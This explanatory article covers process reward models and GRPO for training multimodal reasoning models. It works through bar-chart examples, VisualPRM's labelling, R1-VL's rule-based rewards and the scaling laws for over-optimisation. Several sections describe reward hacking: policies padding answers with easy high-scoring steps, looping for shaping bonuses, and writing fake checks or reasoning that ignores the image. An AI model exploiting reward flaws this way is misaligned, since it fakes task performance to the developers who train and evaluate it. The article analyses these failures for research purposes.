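# Multi-step reward models for reinforcement learning of long multi-turn reasoning in multimodal models

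## What a multi-step reward is and how it can help or mislead

A multi-step reward model, usually called a process reward model (PRM), scores the intermediate steps of another model's work on a task, not only the final result. Developers use PRMs to pick the best of several finished answers, to filter training data, and to supply the training signal in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and shifts towards whatever scored well. Since 2025, several research groups have tried PRMs in reinforcement learning of multimodal models, which are language models that also take images or video as input, to get them to reason for longer and answer more questions correctly. But PRMs make mistakes, and a model trained on their scores can learn to repeat whatever they wrongly reward.

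Reward models entered the training of language models around 2022. Developers trained a network to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then trained the language model using that prediction as the reward. For mathematics and code, it has since become common to use a simpler signal from a fixed rule that compares the final answer with a known one or runs a set of tests. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that such rules need a known answer, and that many of them give feedback only at the end, which is too little to improve the steps in between.

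### A question about a bar chart

Suppose a bar chart shows a shop's monthly sales, and the question is how many more umbrellas than hats the shop sold in March. A good response has three steps: reading the umbrella bar as 14, reading the hat bar as 9, and subtracting to get 5.

A *step* is one unit of written reasoning inside a response, and a *rollout* is one complete attempt at the task. The *policy* is the model being trained. Some policies can also act, for instance by calling a tool that crops and enlarges part of the picture. A *turn* is one such action and the new input it returns, here the enlarged crop, and may contain several steps of reasoning. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. At each point the model is in some state and chooses an action, the environment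 moves to a new state, and training maximises the total reward along the way.

An *outcome reward* scores only the final result, giving 1 for the answer 5 and 0 for anything else. A *process reward* scores a single step or turn. If the policy misreads the hat bar as 6 and answers 8, the outcome reward is 0, which doesn't show where the error occurred. A process reward model (PRM) can score the first step high and the second low.

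The subtraction in the third step, 14 − 6 = 8, is correct, but the answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues distinguish two meanings of a step score. It may record whether the step is correct in itself, in which case the subtraction deserves a high score. Or it may estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from this point, usually by continuing from the step many times and counting the successes, in which case the score should be near zero. Both are called process rewards, but training on them teaches different things.

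Outcome rewards can also credit wrong steps when the final answer is right. A policy that misreads the bars as 15 and 10 still answers 5 and receives the full reward.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Two algorithms dominate this kind of training. The older one, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network alongside the policy to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in text, introduced a cheaper variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It drops the second network and compares rollouts with each other. For each task the policy produces a group of rollouts, each rollout i receives a reward rᵢ, and its *advantage* is

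Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. In words: take the reward, subtract what the group earned on average, and divide by how widely the group's rewards spread. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that rollout more probable, a negative one makes them less probable, and the size of the number sets the strength of the push. If one rollout in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. The full training objective also limits the size of each update and carries a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The measure of that drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL.

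With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that GRPO in this form therefore has no explicit mechanism for telling a good step from a bad one in the same attempt, though it may have an implicit one. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which steps or turns caused the final result. In the bar chart example, the step that misread the hat bar and the step that correctly read the umbrella bar get the same penalty for the wrong answer, 8.

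### Why outcome rewards run dry

If each turn of a longer task goes right with probability 0.95, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the attempt, the chance of success after n turns is 0.95^n.

| Turns | Rollouts that succeed | Groups of eight with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 0.07% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 2.9% |
| 40 | 12.9% | 33% |
| 60 | 4.6% | 69% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95% |

If no attempt in a group succeeds, every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0. Every numerator in the formula is then 0, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator to keep the division defined, so the advantages are exactly zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes this constant in its account of GRPO. Only the KL penalty remains in the objective, and it carries no information about the task. At 60 turns,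 about 69% of groups of eight provide no learning signal about the task, even though the policy gets 95% of turns right. If accuracy per turn drops to 90%, the share rises to almost 99%.

Larger groups help. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often run GRPO with many samples per prompt, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, and at that size only about 5% of the 60-turn groups would contain no success. But those answers were text of at most 1,024 tokens. Sixty-four attempts at a 60-turn task, with new images or video frames at every turn, take far more compute.

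### What step scores can add

If four rollouts all end in a wrong answer and a PRM gives them overall step scores of 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.28, so the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Learning resumes because the policy can move towards the attempt that got furthest and away from the one that failed at once, even though none of them reached the right answer.

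GRPO's formula can amplify noise in this signal from failed attempts. If the four scores were 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the advantages would be the same as before, because GRPO divides by the spread. A gap of 0.01, which may be only noise in the PRM, therefore produces updates as large as a gap of 0.25. The outcome reward can outweigh small scoring errors if a group contains a success, but the PRM alone determines the advantages if every attempt fails.

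Multi-step rewards can also give finer credit assignment, but only if the scores stay attached to their steps. The example above does not do this, since each rollout still ends up with one number. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a process version of GRPO that keeps the step scores separate. It scores the end of every step, normalises each score against all the step scores in the group, and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. If the three steps of the failed bar-chart answer have normalised scores of +1, −1.5 and −0.5, their tokens receive −1, −2 and −0.5, so the step that misreads the hat bar gets the largest penalty. In the paper's comparison, on a 1.3-billion-parameter text model and two benchmarks, this version beat the version with outcome rewards only.

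That result is from early 2024, covers only text, and has not settled the matter. Liu and colleagues find that PRMs are often better than outcome scorers at choosing among finished answers, provided the step scores are reliable. They say the advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes work better and the model being trained can severely exploit PRMs because their scores are noisier. *DeepSeekMath* itself warns against fully trusting any reward signal, citing an estimate that trained human annotators got about 20% of the step labels in the PRM800K dataset wrong.

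The remaining benefit is that a process reward can favour checking a result, or looking at the picture again, at the moment when the policy does it. In the toy model of the 60-turn task, if the policy caught and repaired half of its errors, its effective accuracy per turn would rise from 0.95 to 0.975. The share of successful rollouts would rise from 4.6% to about 22%, and the share of groups without a success would fall from 69% to about 14%. An outcome reward also favours checking in the end, but only when a check happens to turn a wrong answer into a right one, and it then spreads the credit over the whole rollout.

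This is also the easiest of the benefits to fake, because a policy can write "Let me look at the hat bar again" without changing how it uses the image.

### Deeper reasoning and longer text

Papers in this area often plot average response length during training, but longer responses do not necessarily contain deeper reasoning. Reasoning gets deeper when the extra steps extract something new from the image, derive something the answer needs from earlier steps, or correct an error. One can test for this by deleting the extra steps, or altering what they claim, and checking whether the answers get worse. If accuracy stays the same, the policy has learned to write more without reasoning more deeply.

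Length can also grow for reasons unrelated to the PRM. The original GRPO objective averages each rollout's contribution over its tokens. If a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and a wrong answer of 100 tokens have the same advantage, each token of the longer one is penalized a tenth as much. A process reward that gives credit for each step further encourages length.

### The padding problem

A reward that sums the step scores and adds 1 for a correct final answer can favor a long wrong answer over a short correct one. A correct answer in three steps, each scored 0.9, receives 3 × 0.9 + 1 = 3.7, while a wrong answer in ten steps, each scored 0.6, receives 10 × 0.6 = 6.0. This happens even though the PRM rated every step of the correct answer higher. Training on this reward teaches the policy to pad its answers with extra steps.

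Averaging the step scores reverses the order, so the correct answer gets 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 and the wrong one gets 0.6. Adding mediocre steps no longer raises the reward, but adding easy ones still can. For example, an answer with step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 averages 0.7. Adding seven steps that restate the obvious, at 0.95 each, raises the average to about 0.88 without fixing the bad step.

The process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* behaves differently again because it normalises the step scores before summing them. If the two answers above are the whole group and only step scores are used, each 0.9 becomes about +1.83 and each 0.6 about −0.55. The first token of the short answer then has an advantage of about +5.5, and the first token of the long one about −5.5. Steps that score below the group's average now lower the total, but steps above it still raise it. A policy therefore gains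 from every easy, well-scored step it can add, and it gains by stopping early when it is in difficulty.

### Over-optimisation

Padding is an example of *reward hacking*, in which the policy earns reward through a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. This behaviour underlies *reward over-optimisation*, in which training keeps raising the measured reward while the intended performance stalls or falls. Neither requires any intention, because reinforcement learning tries many variations and makes the high-scoring ones more frequent, whether they are excellent or just overrated.

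The search also changes what the PRM has to judge. A PRM is trained on a particular set of reasoning, often from an earlier model, and its scores may be quite accurate within that set. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the PRM's training data, where superficial marks of quality come to dominate the score. Verbosity is the familiar example. Multimodal models can also produce plausible reasoning that does not depend on the image. A PRM trained mostly on genuine misreadings of images may fail to catch fluent reasoning that ignores the image.

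Rewarding every step requires more judgements, any of which can be wrong. More generally, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), each added reward component gives the policy another way to exploit the reward.

The classic measurement of the effect comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of expensive human judgements and called its score the gold reward. They then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers that the gold model had labelled. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

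They did this with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without further training. With d for the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one, the gold reward R followed two simple curves:

- best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both, α is the early gain and β is the damage that builds up with distance. Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-N peak at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles the distance the policy can move before the curve starts to fall. The three researchers chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

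Larger proxies and more proxy training data gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons barely improved on chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. The KL penalty, a standard safeguard, acted much like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score available at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding about the penalty may depend on their settings.

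They also asked whether random noise in the proxy could explain the fall. In the simplest case, the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise of equal variance. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is then real and the other half is noise, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but does not fall. For the gold reward to fall, the proxy must have worse errors, such as heavy-tailed noise or systematically high scores for something bad that optimisation can find.

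The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs. With these methods, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. How the damage scales with the amount of preference data is still unknown, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for it. Their measurements all concern single scores for whole text answers, so they establish the shape of the curve but not where it peaks for a PRM that judges images step by step.

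### When extra rewards are safe

One result in the theory of reinforcement learning says exactly which extra rewards leave the goal of training unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered bonuses for moving from one state s to the next state s′. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to every state, and pay

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

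where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts. Then the policies that are optimal with the bonus are exactly those that were optimal without it. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other kind of added bonus can make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the task.

Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the theorem with a bicycle. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, someone adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives +2 and a move back gives −1, so a rider who circles forever collects more reward than one who reaches the goal. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a simulated bicycle did ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the bonus instead comes from a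 potential that rises by 3 at each stage, the move back loses the 3 that the move forward gained. The two moves then total −2, as they did without the bonus.

This is because the intermediate terms cancel, so the bonuses over a rollout of N moves add up to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The starting term doesn't depend on the policy, but the final term does, and Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that it can break the guarantee. In his example, one ending has reward 0 and potential 1,000, and another has reward 100 and potential 10. With the final term added, the first totals 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the ending with no reward scores higher for any γ above 10/99. Setting the potential to zero wherever a rollout stops fixes this.

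In a reasoning task, the state is the question, the images and everything written so far. Ordinary step scores lack the guarantee because training adds the scores themselves to the reward, while the theorem requires the differences between successive scores. A step that scores 0.6 adds 0.6 to the total even if the policy is no closer to the answer than it was one step earlier, which is the same problem as the bicycle riding in circles. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes this argument against repeated bonuses for each step, which can favour longer attempts and delayed endings. It adds that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change how attempts rank. If the score is treated as a potential, each step earns only the change in score, so ten steps in a row at 0.6 add nothing after the first.

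*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which takes its potentials from a vision-language model, notes that the guarantee holds even when the potential is wrong. But the guarantee covers only the policy that training would reach at the optimum. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) adds that a bad potential can slow learning without limit by steering exploration away from the useful parts of the task.

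*TACO* (2026) writes its tool-use reward as a difference of potentials but does not claim the guarantee, partly because it applies the reward to groups of whole rollouts under GRPO's normalisation. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for language-model agents, but its experiments set all the potentials to zero, so only the final result is rewarded.

Shaping that satisfies the theorem exactly adds the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to every rollout that starts from the same question. The four failures with step scores of 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 would therefore have equal totals, and GRPO would again assign each of them an advantage of zero. The potentials could still guide the policy if the algorithm kept each step's reward separate. In a failed attempt whose potential runs 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and finally 0, the changes are +0.3, −0.7 and −0.1, and the large drop marks the second step as the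 mistake. But a score for the whole rollout that ranks one failure above another always falls outside the theorem's guarantee, and the accuracy of the ranking depends on the model that produced it.

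## How VisualPRM scores the steps of image reasoning

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built VisualPRM, a PRM with 8 billion parameters that picks the best of several answers to a question about an image. They also released its training data and a benchmark of step errors that later groups have used to test their own scorers.

### Labelling two million steps

The training set, VisualPRM400K, starts from existing image questions with known answers. Open multimodal models from the InternVL2.5 family wrote four solutions to each question, and Wang and colleagues split every solution into at most 12 steps. They scored the steps without human labels by having a model continue the solution 16 times from the end of each step. The share of continuations that reached the known answer is the step's Monte Carlo estimate.

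If 4 of the 16 continuations are correct, the step's estimate is 4/16 = 0.25. A step counts as correct and is labeled "+" if its estimate is above zero, so one correct continuation is enough. If all 16 fail, the step is labeled "−". The finished set has about 400,000 solutions and 2 million steps. At 16 continuations per step, that is roughly 32 million continuations in total. About 10% of the steps are labeled "−".

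A "+" therefore means that the model could still reach the right answer from this point, so even a wrong step can get one. In the bar chart example, one solution misreads the hat bar, and most of its continuations end in 8 instead of 5. But in one continuation the model may look at the chart again and correct the number, and in another it may make a second mistake that cancels the first. If even one of the 16 continuations ends in 5, the misreading gets a "+".

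The size of this problem depends on q, the chance that a continuation succeeds after a wrong step. The wrong step gets a "+" with probability 1 − (1 − q)^16, which is 15% for q = 0.01 and 56% for q = 0.05. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing gives q = 0.25, so the wrong step gets a "+" 99% of the time. The rule can also mislabel a correct step. If the problem is so hard that only 5% of continuations succeed, a correct step gets a "−" 44% of the time.

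One example in the dataset shows how noisy the estimates are. The question asks for the date in a scanned letter. The solution's first sentence only announces that steps will follow, and its estimate is 1/16. The next step, general advice about looking for dates, has 3/16, and a step that reads only "Steps broken down:" has 2/16. The estimate jumps to 9/16 at the step that identifies "11/20" in the letter, then drops to 0 at the step that gives 11/20 as the final answer, presumably because the known answer has a different form. The near-empty steps are therefore labeled "+", and the only step labeled "−" is the final answer, which repeats the date from the previous step.

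When Wang and colleagues raised the threshold to require an estimate above 0.25, accuracy with best-of-8 selection fell slightly, from 41.1% to 40.0%. A higher threshold removes some lucky guesses, but it also rejects correct steps in hard problems.

*MM-PRM* (2025) describes another PRM for mathematics with images, which is trained on the estimate itself, without a threshold. A step with 4 successes in 16 therefore has the target 0.25 instead of "+". The paper's reason is that the estimate reflects the difficulty of the problem as well as the quality of the step, so a hard cut-off mislabels steps. Its pipeline produced about 747,000 step labels from 10,000 problems, and best-of-16 selection with the PRM raised its policy's score from 62.9% to 67.6% on MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics. Soft labels keep more information than binary ones, but a wrong step still gets a higher target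 when later steps happen to reach the correct answer.

### A chat with one step per turn

VisualPRM receives each solution as a multi-turn chat. The first message contains the image, the question and the first step, and each later message adds one step. Unlike the turns of a policy that uses tools, these turns add no new information from an environment.

After each message, VisualPRM predicts a single token, "+" or "−", for the latest step, given the image, the question and all the steps so far. It trains on every step, including those after the first mistake, whereas some earlier PRMs learned only from the steps up to that mistake. Training on the later steps gave slightly better selection (41.1% against 40.6%).

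To score a finished answer, Wang and colleagues fill every reply with a placeholder "+" and read the probability the model gives that token at each position. This produces all the step scores in one pass through the network, and the answer's score is their average. Using the lowest step score instead worked almost as well, at 40.4%, but using the highest gave only 35.9%, because most answers open with a step that scores close to 1 even if they go wrong later.

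Wang and colleagues also trained a version that predicts whether a step raised, lowered or preserved the chance of success. This version comes closest to the potential-based rewards of Ng and colleagues, which are based on changes in a score. It did clearly worse, at 37.4%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to noise in the labels. The size of the sampling error supports this explanation. With 16 continuations, the standard error is about 0.11 for an estimate near 0.25 and about 0.15 for the difference between two such estimates, so most small changes between steps are indistinguishable from chance.

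### Choosing among finished answers

The main test was best-of-8, with VisualPRM scoring the responses. The figures are average accuracies, in per cent, over seven benchmarks covering mathematics, logic and university subjects.

| Policy | Without selection | Best of 8 with VisualPRM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V2.6 (8B) | 29.5 | 37.5 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.4 | 45.1 | +3.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.8 | 41.2 | +8.4 |
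| InternVL2.5-26B | 36.9 | 45.8 | +8.9 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 44.4 | 50.7 | +6.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 46.0 | 51.9 | +5.9 |

Only part of the gain comes from the step scores, since eight attempts help even without a scorer. Majority voting, which takes the most frequent final answer, raised InternVL2.5-8B to 38.8%, a gain of 6.0 of the 8.4 points. Wang and colleagues also trained an outcome scorer on nearly the same data, but merged all the steps into one and gave it a single label.

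| Selection method | InternVL2.5-8B, N = 8 | InternVL2.5-8B, N = 128 | MiniCPM-V2.6, N = 8 | MiniCPM-V2.6, N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 38.8 | 40.9 | 33.2 | 35.5 |
| Outcome scorer | 39.7 | 39.7 | 35.8 | 38.2 |
| VisualPRM | 41.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 40.4 |

VisualPRM was best in all four columns. With InternVL2.5-8B, its lead over the outcome scorer grew from 1.5 points to 4.3 because the outcome scorer peaked at 40.4% with 64 candidates and then fell slightly. That drop may be chance, but it is also what early over-optimisation would look like. VisualPRM's score was still rising at 128 candidates.

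The scorer also helped on questions without images, raising the text model Qwen2.5-7B from 75.5% to 81.6% on MATH-500, a set of written mathematics problems. Some of the gain on image questions may therefore come from spotting bad mathematics in the text. The accuracy of the selected answers doesn't show how much comes from this and how much from checking the picture.

### A benchmark of human step labels

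For a more direct test, Wang and colleagues built VisualProcessBench, which has 2,866 solutions written by leading models of the time and divided into 26,950 steps. Thirteen people with university degrees spent three days marking each step as correct, incorrect, or neutral if it added nothing. They marked 7,691 steps as incorrect. A scorer has to find every error in a solution, because newer models sometimes make a mistake and then correct it.

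Macro F1 measures how well a scorer tells correct steps from incorrect ones, by averaging the F1 scores for the two classes. Each F1 score combines the share of steps the scorer assigns to a class that belong there with the share of that class the scorer finds. Because the two classes count equally, a scorer can't do well by labeling every step correct. Random guessing gets 50.

Most open models did little better than guessing when prompted to judge the steps. InternVL2.5-8B scored 48.0 overall, with 76.8 on correct steps and only 19.2 on incorrect ones, because it approved nearly every step. The 78-billion-parameter version scored 52.6. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was an exception at 60.5, about level with the proprietary GPT-4o at 60.3. VisualPRM scored 62.0, so training on noisy labels taught it something about real errors, though its score is still much closer to guessing than to 100.

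### What later studies found in the labels

*Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (Ong, Pala and colleagues, 2025) compared Monte Carlo labels with verdicts from o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions, and each step was labeled both ways, with 16 continuations for the Monte Carlo label. On the samples with errors, the two kinds of label agreed only about 20% of the time. PRMs trained on o4-mini's verdicts selected better answers than PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels alone, at thresholds of 0, 0.5 and 0.9.

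Guessing probably explains part of the disagreement. About two thirds of the data came from RAVEN, a set of visual puzzles with eight answer options. A blind guess is right one time in eight, and at least one of 16 guesses is right 88% of the time, so a threshold of zero would mark most wrong steps as correct.

The verdicts also showed where multimodal reasoning goes wrong. About 86% of the errors that o4-mini found were errors of perception, such as a misread shape or number, and only 14% were errors of reasoning. When Ong and colleagues left the perception errors out of training, the PRM approved every description of an image in a separate test, including 1,000 that contained a deliberate mistake. (URSA, another multimodal PRM, has its own labels for errors of perception.)

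The same study retested VisualPRM with its own policies and prompts. On MathVista, averaged step scores changed accuracy by −1.1 to +0.3 points across four policies. On MMMU, a benchmark of university subjects, one policy gained 2.1 points and the other three lost 0.5 to 3.6. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which both studies tested, the gain on MathVista was 2.5 points in the original paper and 0.3 in the retest. On puzzles it had never trained on, VisualPRM improved accuracy by as much as 16.7 points. Its benefit depends heavily on the policy, the prompt and the task.

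Ong and colleagues' own PRMs worked best when they gave the whole solution one score instead of averaging the step scores, so in practice they were outcome scorers. With Gemma3-27B as the policy, majority voting did just as well, scoring 59.7% while the two PRMs scored 59.7% and 59.6%.

In *VRPRM*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed the scorer rather than the labels. Their model writes out its reasoning about a solution before it judges the steps. They first trained it on 3,600 judgements with written reasoning by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, selected because their verdicts matched the labels in VisualPRM400K. They then used reinforcement learning on another 50,000 labelled solutions, with a reward based mainly on the share of steps where the model's judgement matched the label.

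VRPRM scored 66.0 on VisualProcessBench, and VisualPRM scored 61.0 in the same comparison. Without its written reasoning, VRPRM scored only 53.7. Both models scored lower at finding the first error in a solution, with VisualPRM at 25.6 and VRPRM at 49.7. An ordinary Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted to judge the steps, scored 48.4 on this task. Low scores here matter for credit assignment because the first error is often the step that an update should discourage.

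Chen and colleagues also report that VRPRM reached 96.5% on the logic benchmark LogicVista in best-of-N selection, choosing among 128 answers per question from InternVL2.5-8B. At least one of the answers was right for 98.7% of the questions, so VRPRM would have found a right answer almost every time there was one. That is hard to reconcile with its step score of 66, and the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

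Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that text PRMs mostly err by accepting incorrect steps. Qwen-PRM-7B, a widely used PRM, recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of incorrect ones. They trace this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73% of the steps are correct but only 14% of the solutions are, because a solution with one fatal error usually has many correct steps around it. The imbalance is greater in VisualPRM400K, where about 90% of the steps are labelled "+". The same bias is therefore plausible in VisualPRM, though their experiments did not cover multimodal PRMs.

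PRISM, the proposed remedy, trains the PRM on pairs of possible next steps for the same partial solution, one right and one wrong, and rewards it for ranking the right one higher. Many of the wrong steps come from later in the same solution, where they would be valid, so the PRM has to learn to judge whether a step follows from what precedes it. PRISM cut the share of wrong steps that the PRM approved from 69% to 47%, but the share of correct steps that it rejected rose from 4% to 13%.

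Agrawal and colleagues argue that this is a good trade, and for best-of-N they prove it in a simple case. Suppose a scorer only accepts or rejects whole answers, a fraction p of the answers is right, and the scorer accepts every right answer and a fraction α of the wrong ones. As N grows, the chance of choosing a right answer approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

If a third of the answers are right and the scorer accepts half of the wrong ones (α = 0.5), accuracy can't exceed 50%, however many answers the policy generates. Halving α to 0.25 raises that limit to 67%. A scorer that rejects some right answers but never accepts a wrong one has no such limit and only requires more samples.

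### Selecting answers and training on their scores

Wang and colleagues used VisualPRM only to choose among finished answers from a fixed policy, which limits the damage a flaw in the scorer can do. If VisualPRM overrates a kind of answer that the policy produces once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-8 returns that kind at most 0.08% of the time, and best-of-128 at most 1.3%. Measured by KL divergence, as in Gao and colleagues' curves, best-of-N moves the output by at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.2 for N = 8 and 3.9 for N = 128.

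Reinforcement learning has no such cap because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. If every update raises the odds of the overrated answer by 10%, 100 updates multiply them by almost 14,000. An answer that began at 1 in 10,000, too rare to affect any of the best-of-N tables, would then make up more than half of the output.

The letter example suggests one such flaw. Its near-empty steps have positive labels, and VisualPRM averages its step scores, so adding easy steps could raise a response's score. A policy trained on that average could learn to add such steps. Wang and colleagues' experiments could not have revealed this because they used fixed policies.

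Ong and colleagues had their PRMs choose each next step while the policy was generating an answer, instead of choosing among complete answers. This was generally the weakest of their three methods, and it lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on a set of algorithmic puzzles from 29.9% to about 28%. They suggest that the highest-scoring step at a given point may not lead to the best solution.

Training can also magnify an error in a single score. Agrawal and colleagues start from the standard objective that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each step by exp(r/β), up to a normalising constant, where r is the step's score. If a wrong step should score 0.2 but scores 0.7, and β is 0.1, the error multiplies the step's probability before normalisation by e⁵, or about 148.

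They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter text model with GRPO, once with Qwen-PRM-7B as the reward and once with PRISM. The model trained with PRISM scored higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (42.5% against 31.2%), and on two other benchmarks. It scored slightly lower on two more, and both models scored zero on the last. The comparison does not include the model before training or a run with an outcome reward, so it shows that the choice of PRM affects the results but not whether either PRM improved the model.

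## Step rewards from fixed rules in R1-VL

A policy can exploit the errors of a trained PRM, and VisualPRM's noisy labels suggest these errors are hard to avoid. In *R1-VL*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used fixed rules instead of a PRM. Their method, StepGRPO, checks each response for parts of a known solution and for a required layout, and adds the results to the usual reward for a correct answer. They applied it to Qwen2-VL models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and called the resulting models R1-VL.

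### Warm-up on worked solutions

The policy first learns to reproduce the step-by-step solutions in Mulberry-260k, a dataset of image questions for which several models searched together for good reasoning. Solutions in this style describe the image, name the ideas the problem needs, work through numbered steps and then give the answer.

*R1-VL* (2025) was released with instructions to remove the collection's examples of reflective reasoning before the warm-up. The policy therefore gets no direct training in reviewing its work at this stage, and neither of the later rewards gives credit for it.

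For reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues sampled 10,000 questions from the same collection, so the policy had probably already trained on worked solutions to many of them. The policy made four attempts at each question, each limited to 1,024 tokens.

### The accuracy reward

Before this stage, GPT-4 reads the reference solution to each question and extracts its key steps, which are fragments of text rather than full steps of reasoning. Under the prompt in the supplement to *R1-VL* (2025), GPT-4 must list up to three names or numbers from the image description, the core concepts, and the essential variables and equations from each numbered step. It must copy every item exactly, and a phrase may have at most two words. Zhang and colleagues then add equivalent spellings, so that "6/3 = 2" also matches "6 divided by 3 equals 2".

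If k is the share of key steps that appear in the response, the accuracy reward is

- 1 + αk for a correct final answer,
- αk for a wrong one,
- 0 if the response gives no answer.

Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.1. In their example, a response matches 3 of 6 key steps, so k = 0.5. It earns 1.05 if its answer is correct and 0.05 if it is wrong. Matching all six would raise these figures to 1.1 and 0.1, so a wrong answer always earns less than a right one on this reward. Repeating a key step doesn't raise k, so the simplest form of padding adds no reward.

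### The validity reward

The other reward is 1 if the response contains a background analysis (the image description and the rationale), step-by-step reasoning and a final answer, in that order, and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a test of completeness and logic, but it tests logic only by checking the order of the parts, so a response whose third step contradicts its second can still get a reward of 1.

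The total reward is the sum of the two. For a response that matches 3 of 6 key steps, the possible totals are:

| Final answer | Layout | Accuracy reward | Validity reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Complete | 1.05 | 1 | 2.05 |
| Correct | Faulty | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Wrong | Complete | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Wrong | Faulty | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The right layout earns as much reward as the correct answer. A wrong answer in the right layout therefore scores the same as a correct answer in the wrong layout, or higher if it matches more key steps. This may matter little in practice, because the warm-up teaches the layout. If all four attempts follow it, each receives the extra point, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

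### Scoring steps without crediting them

Zhang and colleagues compute k over the whole response and add the accuracy and validity rewards into one number per rollout. GRPO turns that number into one advantage for the whole response. Steps therefore don't receive their own rewards, although *R1-VL* suggests they do by writing both rewards as functions of a single step.

In the bar chart example, suppose the key steps are the umbrella reading of 14, the hat reading of 9 and the subtraction 14 − 9 = 5. All four attempts use the correct layout but give a wrong answer. In one attempt, the model reads the umbrella bar correctly but misreads the hat bar as 6, so the attempt matches one of the three key steps and gets a reward of 1.033. The other three match no key steps and get 1. The advantages are about +1.73 for the attempt with the match and −0.58 for each of the others. Every token of the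 matching attempt gets +1.73, including those in the sentence that misreads the hat bar, so the update makes that mistake more likely too.

StepGRPO uses the intermediate steps to compute a reward, but it does not give different steps different updates. The policy can still learn to read the hat bar, because attempts that read it correctly will match more key steps on average. But it has to learn this from many comparisons between whole attempts, as it would with an outcome reward. The process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* keeps each score attached to its step. StepGRPO could do something similar, since a text match has a position in the response, but it uses only the number of matches.

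The count has the most influence when all four attempts share a layout and either all succeed or all fail. Their rewards then differ only because of the count, and GRPO magnifies even small differences by dividing by the spread of the rewards. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 would therefore leave the advantages in such a group almost unchanged.

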